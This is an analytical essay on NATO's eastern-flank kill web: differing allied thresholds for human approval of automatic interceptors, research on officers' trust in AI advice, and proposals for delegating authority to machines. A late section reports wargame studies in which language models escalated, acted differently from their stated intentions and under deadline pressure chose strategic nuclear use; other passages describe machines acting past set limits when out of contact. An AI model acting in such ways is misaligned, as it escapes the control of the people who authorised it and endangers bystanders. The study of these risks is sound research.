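The German and American texts cited by Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, are too vague to serve as the documented proof he claims that allies' thresholds diverge. A German minister who opposed weapons wholly outside human control could still accept an interceptor that fires automatically within an area that officers define and supervise, and an American commander could decide that appropriate judgement meant approving each shot. The differences that would matter in combat are in rules of engagement and national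 caveats, most of which are secret. Gent's complaint about permissions is better evidence of these differences, because he is trying to connect the forces concerned.

### Two more years in Geneva

A treaty might have given the allies a common rule. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for government experts to develop an instrument within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports.

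Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

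On this timetable, the experts may finish more than a year after the eastern-flank network begins operating. Even a strong treaty might leave the allies' problem largely unsolved. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict others. The prohibitions would not cover a reliable interceptor that attacks only drones, and states would still have to decide who may authorise it to fire.

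### Whose threshold governs?

Oktenli asks what happens when two allies operate the same kill chain but their rules require a human decision at different points. If the system proposes strikes faster than anyone can properly review them, whose threshold governs, and who is accountable if the allies disagree? He argues that NATO has made its machines compatible but has not aligned the authority under which they act. A cautious government could discover afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade. He writes that the danger between allies is that one member's permissive rule commits all of them, whereas between enemies it is that one side mistakes an automatic response for an attack. He acknowledges that this is not yet a crisis.

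He sees three candidates for responsibility: the state whose platform carried out the strike, the state whose sensors cued it, and the commander who configured the network and so determined when it would fire. No one has designated any of them in advance. In the hypothetical strike on a bus, the platform was Norwegian, the sensors were Estonian, and the Spanish officer had configured the network.

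In a kill web, each of them could blame the others. The platform's owner may have relied entirely on another country's identification of the target. The sensors' owner may not have known which weapon would respond, or whether a person would check that identification first. The commander might reply that he had only entered limits that governments gave him and could not inspect the software of every national system connected to the network.

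Oktenli says "command responsibility" could plausibly lie with any of the three, but in law the term applies only to individuals. For the two states the issue is attribution, and an inquiry could find more than one of the three responsible.

The software's configuration may settle by default which ally's rules apply. An article in The Cove claims that Australian commanders who deploy with coalition partners in practice follow whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. In the article's hypothetical case, an officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike that a partner's AI has recommended, and he asks his legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" If a network fired automatically, he would have no chance to ask, because whoever configured the software would already have chosen the standard.

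### Sixty seconds to impact

This example and its timings are invented. A drone is 60 seconds from an allied ammunition depot when ally C's microphones detect it. The network, which an officer from ally B configured, takes 10 seconds to relay the track to ally A's interceptor drone. One operator needs 20 seconds to review a target, and a consultation between the nations takes 45 seconds.

Ally A requires a person to approve each shot. Ally B allows automatic fire at any uncrewed aircraft inside an agreed block of airspace. Ally C regards shooting down an approaching drone as self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation.

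| Procedure | Earliest launch | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| B's rule, with the drone inside the box | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| C's rule | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| A's rule, with an operator's approval | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| The nations consult, and no operator reviews | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |
| An operator reviews, then the nations consult | 75 seconds | None, since the drone hit 15 seconds earlier |

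A's rule makes defence more expensive but still possible. An interceptor flying at 250 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 kilometres in 50 seconds and 2.1 kilometres in 30. Each of A's interceptors could therefore protect a smaller area, and A would need nearly three times as many to cover the same ground. A government might well accept that expense to have a person look first. But consultation between governments would leave only five seconds, and an interceptor could then save the depot only if it was already within about 350 metres.

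Suppose the network follows B's rule and launches an interceptor after 10 seconds, and the target turns out to be another ally's reconnaissance drone with a broken transponder. The three allies would describe the shot differently, each accurately under its own rules. B's officer would say that an advance authorisation covered the shot and that the mistake was in identifying the target. C would call it self-defence based on an honest error. A, whose interceptor it was, would say that the weapon acted outside its authority because no operator had approved the shot.

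Whether A's rule or B's is stricter depends on where the drone is, so the rules can't be ranked from strict to permissive with A at one end and C at the other. If the drone approaches from outside the agreed box, B's rule forbids automatic fire, while A's operator can look at the target and approve the shot. This complicates Oktenli's own suggestion that a shared system should default to the most restrictive threshold.

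### Whether the commander and the rules of engagement settle it

A NATO officer could reasonably object that the allies already have an answer, because a coalition has a commander and the Council approves rules of engagement before an operation begins. The three governments can argue about those rules before anyone deploys, and if the rules permit interceptors to fire at drones inside the box, the network should follow them.

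Oktenli replies that machine speed leaves no time for the commander's decision. NATO's targeting procedure moves through phases with decision points for the commander, and states build autonomous kill chains to run faster than that. He is right about decisions on individual shots, because a commander cannot always make one within 60 seconds. But he overlooks advance authorisation, which is also an exercise of command, and which B's officer gave when he configured the network.

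In the example, the objection succeeds if all three allies have accepted the same rule without caveats. The interceptor then launches after 10 seconds, and everyone knows on whose authority. The objection can still succeed if an ally adds a caveat. If A insists on approval for shots by its own weapons, engineers can attach that condition to every interceptor A owns, so A's interceptors launch after 30 seconds and B's after 10.

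Choosing which rule to apply becomes difficult if an ally attaches conditions to its data. C might decide, for example, that its microphones must not contribute to any strike that nobody has reviewed. The network would then have to identify the sources of each track before applying a rule. In a kill web, a track may combine data from C's microphones and A's radar with a satellite image from a fourth country, and it is unclear how much of C's data a track would have to contain for C's condition to apply. The planned data system lets each country store its data in its own cloud and pass detections to others. Published descriptions do not explain whether a state's conditions on the use of force would be passed on with the detections.

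Governments have recently been more willing to settle such questions in advance than Hill's 2020 warning might suggest. In June 2026, DroneXL, citing Politico, described a proposal to let NATO's top commander move air defences and change their readiness without asking each capital. The following month the allies agreed to let pilots over the Baltic states destroy direct threats. Both measures rely on a pilot or an officer to judge the threat. General Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, has said that the decision to shoot down a drone depends partly on what is beneath it and the danger to people there. For an automatic interceptor, someone would have to make that judgement beforehand when setting the box in which it may fire, for instance by leaving out the airspace above towns.

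Allied staffs already negotiate these questions informally and under time pressure, according to Oktenli's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*. That may work for officers who know one another and share a headquarters, but their informal agreements don't affect a network unless someone enters them into its software.

The invented 60 seconds is also a demanding assumption. On 29 May 2026, a Russian drone flew for about four minutes inside Romanian airspace before it struck a block of flats in Galați and injured two people. With the example's timings, relay, review and consultation would have taken 75 seconds, leaving about 165 for the interception. If the eastern-flank sensors detect drones earlier, as NATO intends, people will often have more time to decide. The conflict between thresholds would then be worst for drones detected late and in large attacks with too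 many targets for governments to discuss.

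## How officers weigh procedure against speed when a machine advises or acts

The engineers connecting NATO's eastern-flank sensors to weapons need governments to say which shots a person must approve. Military professionals disagree about how much time a war with Russia would leave for checking. Mike Hart, a retired air vice-marshal who spent more than 30 years as an intelligence officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues for far less checking. In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025), he claims that the alliance could not find, approve and strike targets fast enough in a war against an opponent of comparable strength.

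### Hart's case for delegating beforehand

During the Libyan campaign of 2011, NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day, although Libya was a relatively weak state. Hart expects a peer war to require hundreds a day. He attributes the Libyan figure only partly to a shortage of aircraft. NATO also had too few accredited targeting specialists, computers that processed data too slowly, and what he calls the "legal and policy friction" of a multinational alliance. He wants AI and NATO-run cloud computing to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding staff.

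Hart also expects communications to fail. In Iraq and Afghanistan, allied aircraft sent their data to analysts, often on another continent, and commanders waited for the results. The enemy there could not jam the links or destroy the headquarters, but Russia might do both. Hart imagines a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish troops in the Baltic region, cut off from their superiors but still sharing what they see and attacking targets together. They could do that only if they already had the authority, so he calls for mission command with authority delegated to the lowest appropriate level.

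Hart wants commanders to vary their control over weapons according to the target, which he compares to adjusting an electric current with a rheostat. They would keep tight control of strikes on strategic targets that might provoke nuclear escalation, and loosen it for strikes on artillery and missile launchers, which he thinks allies must attack faster than people can decide. At the loosest setting, no person would be directly involved, and Hart wants commanders, lawyers and politicians to train until they are comfortable with that. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, similarly says that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer an adequate answer to unease about military AI.

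Hart advises Oracle, a company that sells cloud computing, so he has an interest in the remedy. The tenfold increase is a design goal, and he cites no trial that achieved it. He also gives no figure for how long legal review takes or how many mistakes it prevents. His Libyan numbers therefore show that the whole process was slow, but not that approval was the slow part. The argument about lost communications is stronger. If the corvette's captain cannot reach anybody, he must either rely on advance authorisation or hold fire.

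### What each check is for

Marcel Scherrenburg of the Netherlands' 1 Civil and Military Interaction Command defends what Hart calls friction. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, published by NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, Scherrenburg describes legal compliance, ethical standards and a transparent chain of command as safeguards that protect lives, "not just bureaucratic wishes". A summary of a symposium held by NATO's Science and Technology Organization warns of human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)".

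Whether a check is worth its time depends on what it can catch. Headquarters differ in how they name and order the steps before a strike, but most processes include something like these:

| Step | Purpose | What people can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Establishing what an object is and whose it is | The evidence required, but not whether this object meets the standard |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Predicting who else a strike would hurt, and choosing a weapon and time that reduce the harm | Places to avoid, but not who happens to be passing |
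| Legal review | Checking the target, the expected harm and the rules of engagement | Much of it, for a class of targets in a known area |
| National consultation | Letting a government apply its caveats before its forces or data contribute | Much of it, if the government can describe what it would refuse |
| Commander's authorisation | Weighing the strike against the operation's purpose and making somebody answerable | A class of acts within stated limits |
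| Final confirmation | Catching changes while somebody can still stop the attack | Only the conditions for stopping |

The alliance cannot drop all of these procedures just to move faster. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most NATO members, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. It also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Consultation also has a political purpose. If a government learns afterwards that its radar guided a strike its own rules forbade, it may withdraw the radar. The resulting gap in the network could lose the alliance more time than the consultation would have taken.

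Hart's proposal works best for the steps that depend on the type of target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters faces 300 targets a day and that 270 are classed as guns in open country, which a standing authorisation covers. The staff would have 30 left to review individually, about as many as NATO handled over Libya. But the targets have to be sorted first, and if software does this and wrongly places one in 50 of the 270 in open country, five or six strikes a day will go ahead without the review they needed.

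Scherrenburg describes a similar danger in what he calls binary decisions. When every part of a missile-defence system shows a green signal, the system can fire within its set limits without human approval. This is quick and relieves operators who would otherwise have too many threats to handle. It becomes risky in circumstances the designers did not foresee, because every signal can be green even when the situation as a whole does not justify firing. Colonel Klein's declaration at Kunduz had the same effect as a green signal, and no later step tested it.

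### What NATO's researchers mean by control

Hart and the defenders of procedure disagree less than it seems, because research for NATO also accepts that people cannot always supervise a weapon as it acts. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, draws on four years of work by a NATO research group. The group's working description of human control is that people can make informed choices in time to influence a system, either to achieve a desired effect or to prevent an unwanted one.

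An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the means to change what the system does, either at the time or by setting limits beforehand
- enough time to decide and intervene
- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system, including how good its information is and why it recommends something
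- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different conditions

An officer who has 20 seconds and a button marked "approve" may score well on the first two and badly on the others. Boardman and McNeish call this an illusion of control. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the officer's position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because he would take the blame for a system he could not really influence. The officer's approval would still satisfy a rule that requires a human to approve every shot.

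Boardman and McNeish say people may be unable to supervise a system when an enemy has cut communications, a weapon has to respond too fast, there are too many systems to watch, or the information is too complex. People then have to exercise control earlier, by authorising actions in advance, anticipating the moral and legal problems that could arise, and writing criteria for aborting. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* also demands abort criteria and a means of intervention, even under mission command. Boardman and McNeish add two requirements that Hart does not discuss. Engineers should reassess each system after connecting it to others, and organisations should encourage people to report losing control of a system.

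NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a fuller report on human control on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector says the report identifies 17 possible methods of keeping control, from design guidelines and measures of an operator's awareness to training for whole organisations. A "bowtie" model relates methods that work on individuals to those that work on systems, organisations and society. The research group found no universal solution and hoped that others would develop the methods further. The methods are therefore specialists' proposals, and a headquarters that adopted all 17 would still have to find out which ones improved its officers' decisions.

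In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) draw partly on seven interviews with people from the Danish and American armed forces and industry. They conclude that AI can combine intelligence from different sources faster, but that the volume of data may overwhelm the people who are supposed to oversee it. Seven interviews are too few to show how common this problem is. They recommend telling Danish commanders how a system was trained and tested and what its risks are, so that they can meet the legal standard of a reasonable commander.

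### What officers say they would trust

Most of the research measures only officers' opinions of machines that give advice, though experiments can test whether officers treat that advice sensibly. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, popularised the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which a human directs machines, as a centaur has a human head on an animal's body. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke expect teams in which AI supervises or commands people to become more likely. They call such a team a minotaur, which has an animal's head on a human body. A kill web could come close to this if software chose the target and the weapon and left a soldier to carry out the attack.

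Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who had argued against killer robots in 2007, published a study in 2024 of American cadets' willingness to serve in each kind of team. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) interpret that study and a later experiment by Lushenko as showing that military people trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. Cadets' stated willingness is a useful warning for recruiters, but soldiers seldom choose their commanders, and a cadet who dislikes the idea of taking orders from software may still follow them in combat.

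Lushenko later ran an experiment with more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, on AI that advises on strategy during a crisis. It had a conjoint design, in which respondents judge descriptions of a system whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology in the same way to see which made American service members willing to work with it.

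That gives Hart some reason for concern, because a faster system with weaker oversight might lose the confidence of the officers who have to use it. But the officers answered in October 2023, and many have since had three years' experience of much more capable AI. They were also rating descriptions, under no time pressure.

There is less research among allies outside the United States. Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a 2019 survey of Australian officer cadets about deploying alongside autonomous weapons. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka's *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (2025) used survey data from the same academy and still described the evidence on military personnel as limited.

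### Nine countries and 236 cadets

Two linked experiments measured what people did when a machine advised them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the first in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples represented adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and urban adults in Russia and China. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

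Participants saw pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten attempts, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After each answer, a teammate usually offered a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct. In some rounds participants learned that their team could not reach them and received no advice.

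The nine-country survey tested for automation bias, the habit Hawley saw in Patriot crews, and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias followed a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to be overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents (0.28%) answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 14% of the cadets. If the pattern holds for officers, a single introductory course could make them trust a machine more than they should.

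For the comparison with cadets, the researchers counted the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI.

| | Young, university-educated public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages above include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers would follow its advice, less than half the public's 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, views of AI and skill at the task. The adjustment for skill matters because people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. In practice rounds, the public scored only 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, while the cadets scored 77%.

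Cadets also rightly gave weight to testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Trabucco and Larsen want Danish commanders to have information about such testing.

The figures for rejected advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 524 advised rounds whether or not the AI disagreed. The table has 516, so it seems to include many cadets who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it. If so, 44% greatly overstates their aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not tell distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

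Aversion to a machine's advice can still lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information. An investigator might recommend giving the machine more authority after studying only this case, or less after studying only the Patriot shootdowns.

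The researchers cannot show that West Point's training caused the cadets' better results, because people who apply there may already differ from other students. AI also became part of ordinary life in the three years between the surveys, which could explain part of the gap. Cadets took about 12 minutes and earned a trivial amount of course credit, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a tired officer would act with lives at stake. It also could not detect omissions, such as missing a threat because the machine raised no alert. An officer supervising an automatic network is at least as likely to make that mistake.

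### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A study with a more realistic task also found more distrust than blind trust. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the study's abstract, which says that 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. Two experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

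The result weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes, but it is not completely reassuring. Reluctance to accept a recommendation that would kill many bystanders may be good judgement, and calling it aversion implies that the participants should have trusted the machine more. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. A headquarters that added explanations to speed up approvals would need to check whether officers were also approving more strikes they should reject.

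Israeli personnel have worked with such systems in wartime under one set of national rules. An officer in a NATO headquarters may have to judge a recommendation that an ally's software produced from a third country's data, and the abstract does not indicate how the officer would treat it.

### Experts and a weapon that had already fired

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how people respond after a machine acts. It reports a wargame with 214 national-security experts from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, divided into 48 teams. They played senior American officials advising the president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, in which Chinese militia boats were crowding an American aircraft-carrier group.

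The carrier group had a new AI defence system that could fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. Full autonomy made it 25 to 30% more effective in combat. The commander asked for authority to use it, and each team recommended rules of engagement. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The organisers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85% of the time, and told others 95 to 99%. They also varied how well the crew had trained.

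Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended. That is worrying because, over 200 encounters, a system that is right 85% of the time would make 30 mistakes, and one that is right 99% of the time would make two. The West Point cadets, by contrast, had responded to information about testing. Perhaps the experts focused mostly on China, or perhaps 48 teams were too few to reveal a moderate effect. Either way, giving officials an accuracy figure does not guarantee that they will use it.

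In the second half, the president had approved the weapon regardless of what the team had recommended. After three days, a destroyer in the automated system fired on the militia boats and caused many casualties. The organisers told the teams that the system had not performed as intended. In some teams' scenarios China wanted to exploit the crisis, while in others it wanted to calm it, and this did change the responses. Teams that had chosen aggressive options in the first half did so again 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had chosen cautious ones. But the researchers counted defending the fleet and gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, so the percentages don't mean that nearly every team wanted to fight.

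The weapon in this game misfired, but the president had authorised its use. Participants chose among diplomatic, economic and military responses to China. The response form had no question about who had authority over the weapon or whether to leave it switched on. America's allies had no part in the decision, and according to the briefing after the shooting, they were keeping silent until they saw what Washington would do.

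### Language models as players

Lamparth and colleagues also had three now outdated OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices, and the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed.

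GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers gave it the president's three priorities, which included an instruction to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, but they became less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The priorities made all three models less restrained, but in different ways, so a commander could not assume that a replacement model would respond to the same statement of intent in the same way.

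In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

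Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. This matters for Hart's proposal because an army that tested a model without time pressure, then delegated authority to it for emergencies, could find that the model behaved differently in an emergency.

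Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the computer replaced a player's action with a more violent one, to represent miscommunication, technical failure or unauthorised action. Only the player whose action had changed knew that it was an accident. A government whose drone has attacked the wrong target has the same difficulty convincing an adversary or an ally that nobody ordered the attack. But the game combined the three causes into one event, and no people took part, so it cannot show whether officers would believe such an explanation. Newer versions of the models have also been released since, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has extended this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

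### A machine that acts without authorisation in an allied headquarters

None of these studies tests how officers in a multinational headquarters respond when a machine has already acted without authorisation. The cadets could take back their answer before anything happened, the Israeli personnel judged recommendations, and the wargame's teams all represented the same government, which had approved the weapon.

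A suitable exercise would not be hard to design. Staff from several allies, each following its real national rules, could run an automated defence and receive a report that one interceptor has fired outside its permitted area while 20 more of the same type are in the air. Observers could record how long the staff took to decide whether to ground the others, who claimed the authority to do so, and when each government heard about it. Grounding them might leave a city undefended, so stopping the machines would not always be the cautious choice, nor letting them continue the fast one.

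The organisers could also vary what the interceptor hit, telling some staffs that it destroyed an enemy drone, some that it fell in an empty field, and others that it brought down an allied aircraft. If only the last group grounded the remaining interceptors, the headquarters would be judging the incident by the damage it caused, as Services Australia did with the Medicare break-in.

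## Proposals for delegating authority to machines in an alliance

If a headquarters grounds its interceptors after one has fired outside its area, it cannot undo any damage from that shot. Four proposals published since 2023 try to settle beforehand what a machine may do when nobody can approve each act. Hepworth and colleagues propose that the machine work from a commander's intent. Devitt (2023), in an earlier chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that an officer sign a detailed directive before the mission. Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its authority threshold to the system they share. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every machine and every delegation of authority over it.

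All four are still proposals, illustrated with fictional or hypothetical missions, and there is no public record of an allied exercise that tested any of them.

| Proposal | Who writes what | When the check takes place | In a situation nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | The commander states a purpose, priorities and limits | Before departure and through reports on the way | The machine serves the purpose, even past a limit if it cannot reach the commander |
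| Advance control directive | Specialists draft a directive and a commander signs it | In simulation beforehand and from records afterwards | The machine follows the directive, whose drafters must say what happens if no scenario fits |
| Declared threshold | Each ally states when it requires a human decision | At the moment of action | The strictest declared threshold applies |
| Registered delegation | Planners pair an order with fixed rules and an officer approves it | Before every act | The machine refuses to act or asks a named commander |

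### A vehicle that works from intent

Hepworth and colleagues imagine a casualty evacuation in which enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle that the army trained, tested and certified for such work months earlier. The commander gives a spoken order in ordinary language, including the end state that the wounded soldier reaches surgery. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground and could draw fire onto the rest of the unit. The second runs under trees, where debris may block it. The third is the best hidden, but it is so steep that the vehicle might run out of power.

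The commander chooses the route under the trees. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report at once if its risk of detection rises above the normal limit, and he sets the 5% limit on detours. The vehicle then repeats the mission, the route and the main limits back to him, as a junior officer would, so he can correct any misunderstanding before the vehicle leaves.

The whole team shares the controls. Engineers have certified the software, a medic follows the soldier's vital signs on a tablet, the commander receives reports, and the vehicle keeps a log for review.

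The vehicle has more freedom when it loses contact. With a working link, it makes small changes itself and asks about larger ones. When a fallen tree forces a 7% detour and its message doesn't get through, it switches to a failsafe mode, relaxes the limit on changes it can make itself, and acts on the purpose of the order. That suits casualty evacuation, because waiting by the tree could kill the casualty. An armed machine that has lost contact will usually do less harm by holding fire, so its failsafe should reduce its freedom. A commander who gives orders by intent would have to say, for each mission, whether stopping or carrying on is more dangerous.

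Critics doubt that anyone can express intent in a form that a machine will follow reliably. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, write that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately, and they want a person to approve every target. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes the weakness to the step where software has to turn an authorisation into goals of its own, because any error there affects everything it does later.

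The commander's 5% limit can be read in two ways. It mentions only leaving the route, so it may not cover the 2 to 3% that the vehicle had already added to the journey time by slowing down. If it does, the detour brings the total to 9 or 10%. On a journey planned to take an hour, the delay is about four minutes if only the detour counts and up to six if the slowing down counts too. A human driver would look at the soldier and judge which figure the commander cared about.

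Hepworth and colleagues reply that they are not trying to predict every action. They would give the machine constraints and preferences modelled on the law, ethics and doctrine that guide its commander, and have commanders train with it until they know its limits. Armies also manage with incomplete orders to people, but their officers fill the gaps using years of shared training. An exercise shows only what the machine does in situations the trainers set up.

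People can also misread a machine's behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it had bonded with him, when a quirk in its programming had biased it toward familiar data. If they trusted it for that reason, they could be badly wrong about what it would do next.

### A directive signed before the mission

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes her model from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have written advance care directives that state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. She thinks commanders face a similar problem with weapons that react faster than people can, underwater vehicles that do almost nothing for long periods, and swarms with too many members to watch. She proposes making the decisions earlier, when people have time to think.

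A team of lawyers, engineers and other specialists would work with the commander to run the machine through many scenarios in simulation. They would slow down a fast weapon so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one to keep them attentive. They would use the results to draft the directive. It would describe the machine and its operating conditions, the authorised missions and limits, the applicable law, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also set out safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep.

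The directive would make the manufacturer responsible for functions it designed and the commander responsible for behaviour he authorised. Devitt suggests that the signatory should know the machine intimately, and that more senior commanders should understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility.

During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and takes the prescribed action. It hands over its records when contact returns. Devitt's list of the directive's contents has no separate entry for situations that match none of the scenarios, so the drafters would have to cover them, perhaps under safety procedures. One of the less controversial uses she gives is robots that rescue miners from tunnels. She would require a directive for any autonomous weapon that is justified, but does not argue that any particular one is.

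An officer who signed a directive months earlier may not have given informed consent. Devitt accepts that the medical conditions for valid consent should apply. A medical directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with doctors repeatedly rather than once. In her view, a commander who was given partial information to suit somebody's agenda would not be morally responsible for the result. She also warns that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change and the conversations rarely cover enough of what may happen. But she argues that armies can limit machines to tasks people can plan for, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement.

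That answer works well for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but less well for a drone searching a town. A relative or doctor can read a patient's directive at the bedside and see whether it fits, but nobody can do this for a machine that is out of contact. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of practices compiled with 49 specialists, defines human agency as the capacity to foresee a system's effects, decide in time and act in a way that can influence its use. An officer may have all of these abilities when signing a directive, but can no longer influence the machine once it is out of reach.

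A directive should therefore expire on a fixed date, and lapse sooner if anyone changes the software, the rules of engagement or the operating area. The officer who sends the machine out should also have to sign the directive again. The conditions should arguably be stricter than in medicine, because a careless patient mainly harms himself, while a careless commander can harm people near the target who never consented. Devitt points out that the commander also risks legal liability and lasting guilt.

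### Declared thresholds and the cost of the strictest one

Oktenli proposes that each ally declare its authority threshold in a form the software can read before the allies field a shared system. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and log which threshold it applied at the moment of action. The allies would also rehearse disagreements about thresholds in their exercises.

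In the example of the drone approaching an allied depot, no single ally's rule was always the strictest, so the software would have to satisfy all three at once. Waiting for the operator's approval that ally A requires would satisfy all three, both inside and outside the box where ally B allows automatic fire. The interceptor would then launch 30 seconds after detection, instead of 10 seconds under B's rule.

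The defence starts to miss drones when they arrive faster than operators can review them. Suppose that ten drones approach. The defence has the same 60 seconds' warning of each, relaying a track takes 10 seconds, and an operator takes 20 seconds to review it. An interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, so it must launch within 40 seconds of detection. Suppose also that every interceptor launched in time hits, and that operators skip any drone they can no longer stop.

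| How the ten drones arrive | Missed under B's rule, inside the box | Missed under the strictest rule, one operator | Missed under the strictest rule, four operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| One every 10 seconds | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One every 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten operators, the defence would miss no drones in a raid of this size, so governments could avoid the losses by paying for more staff. That becomes much less practical if hundreds of drones arrive together.

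The strictest rule also gives every ally a veto, even one that does not own the interceptors, the radar or the depot. Suppose ally D joins the network and declares that it must be consulted about each shot, and each consultation takes 45 seconds. Even if the consultation runs alongside the operator's review, no interceptor can launch until 55 seconds after detection. All ten drones then reach the depot, however they arrive and however many operators are on duty.

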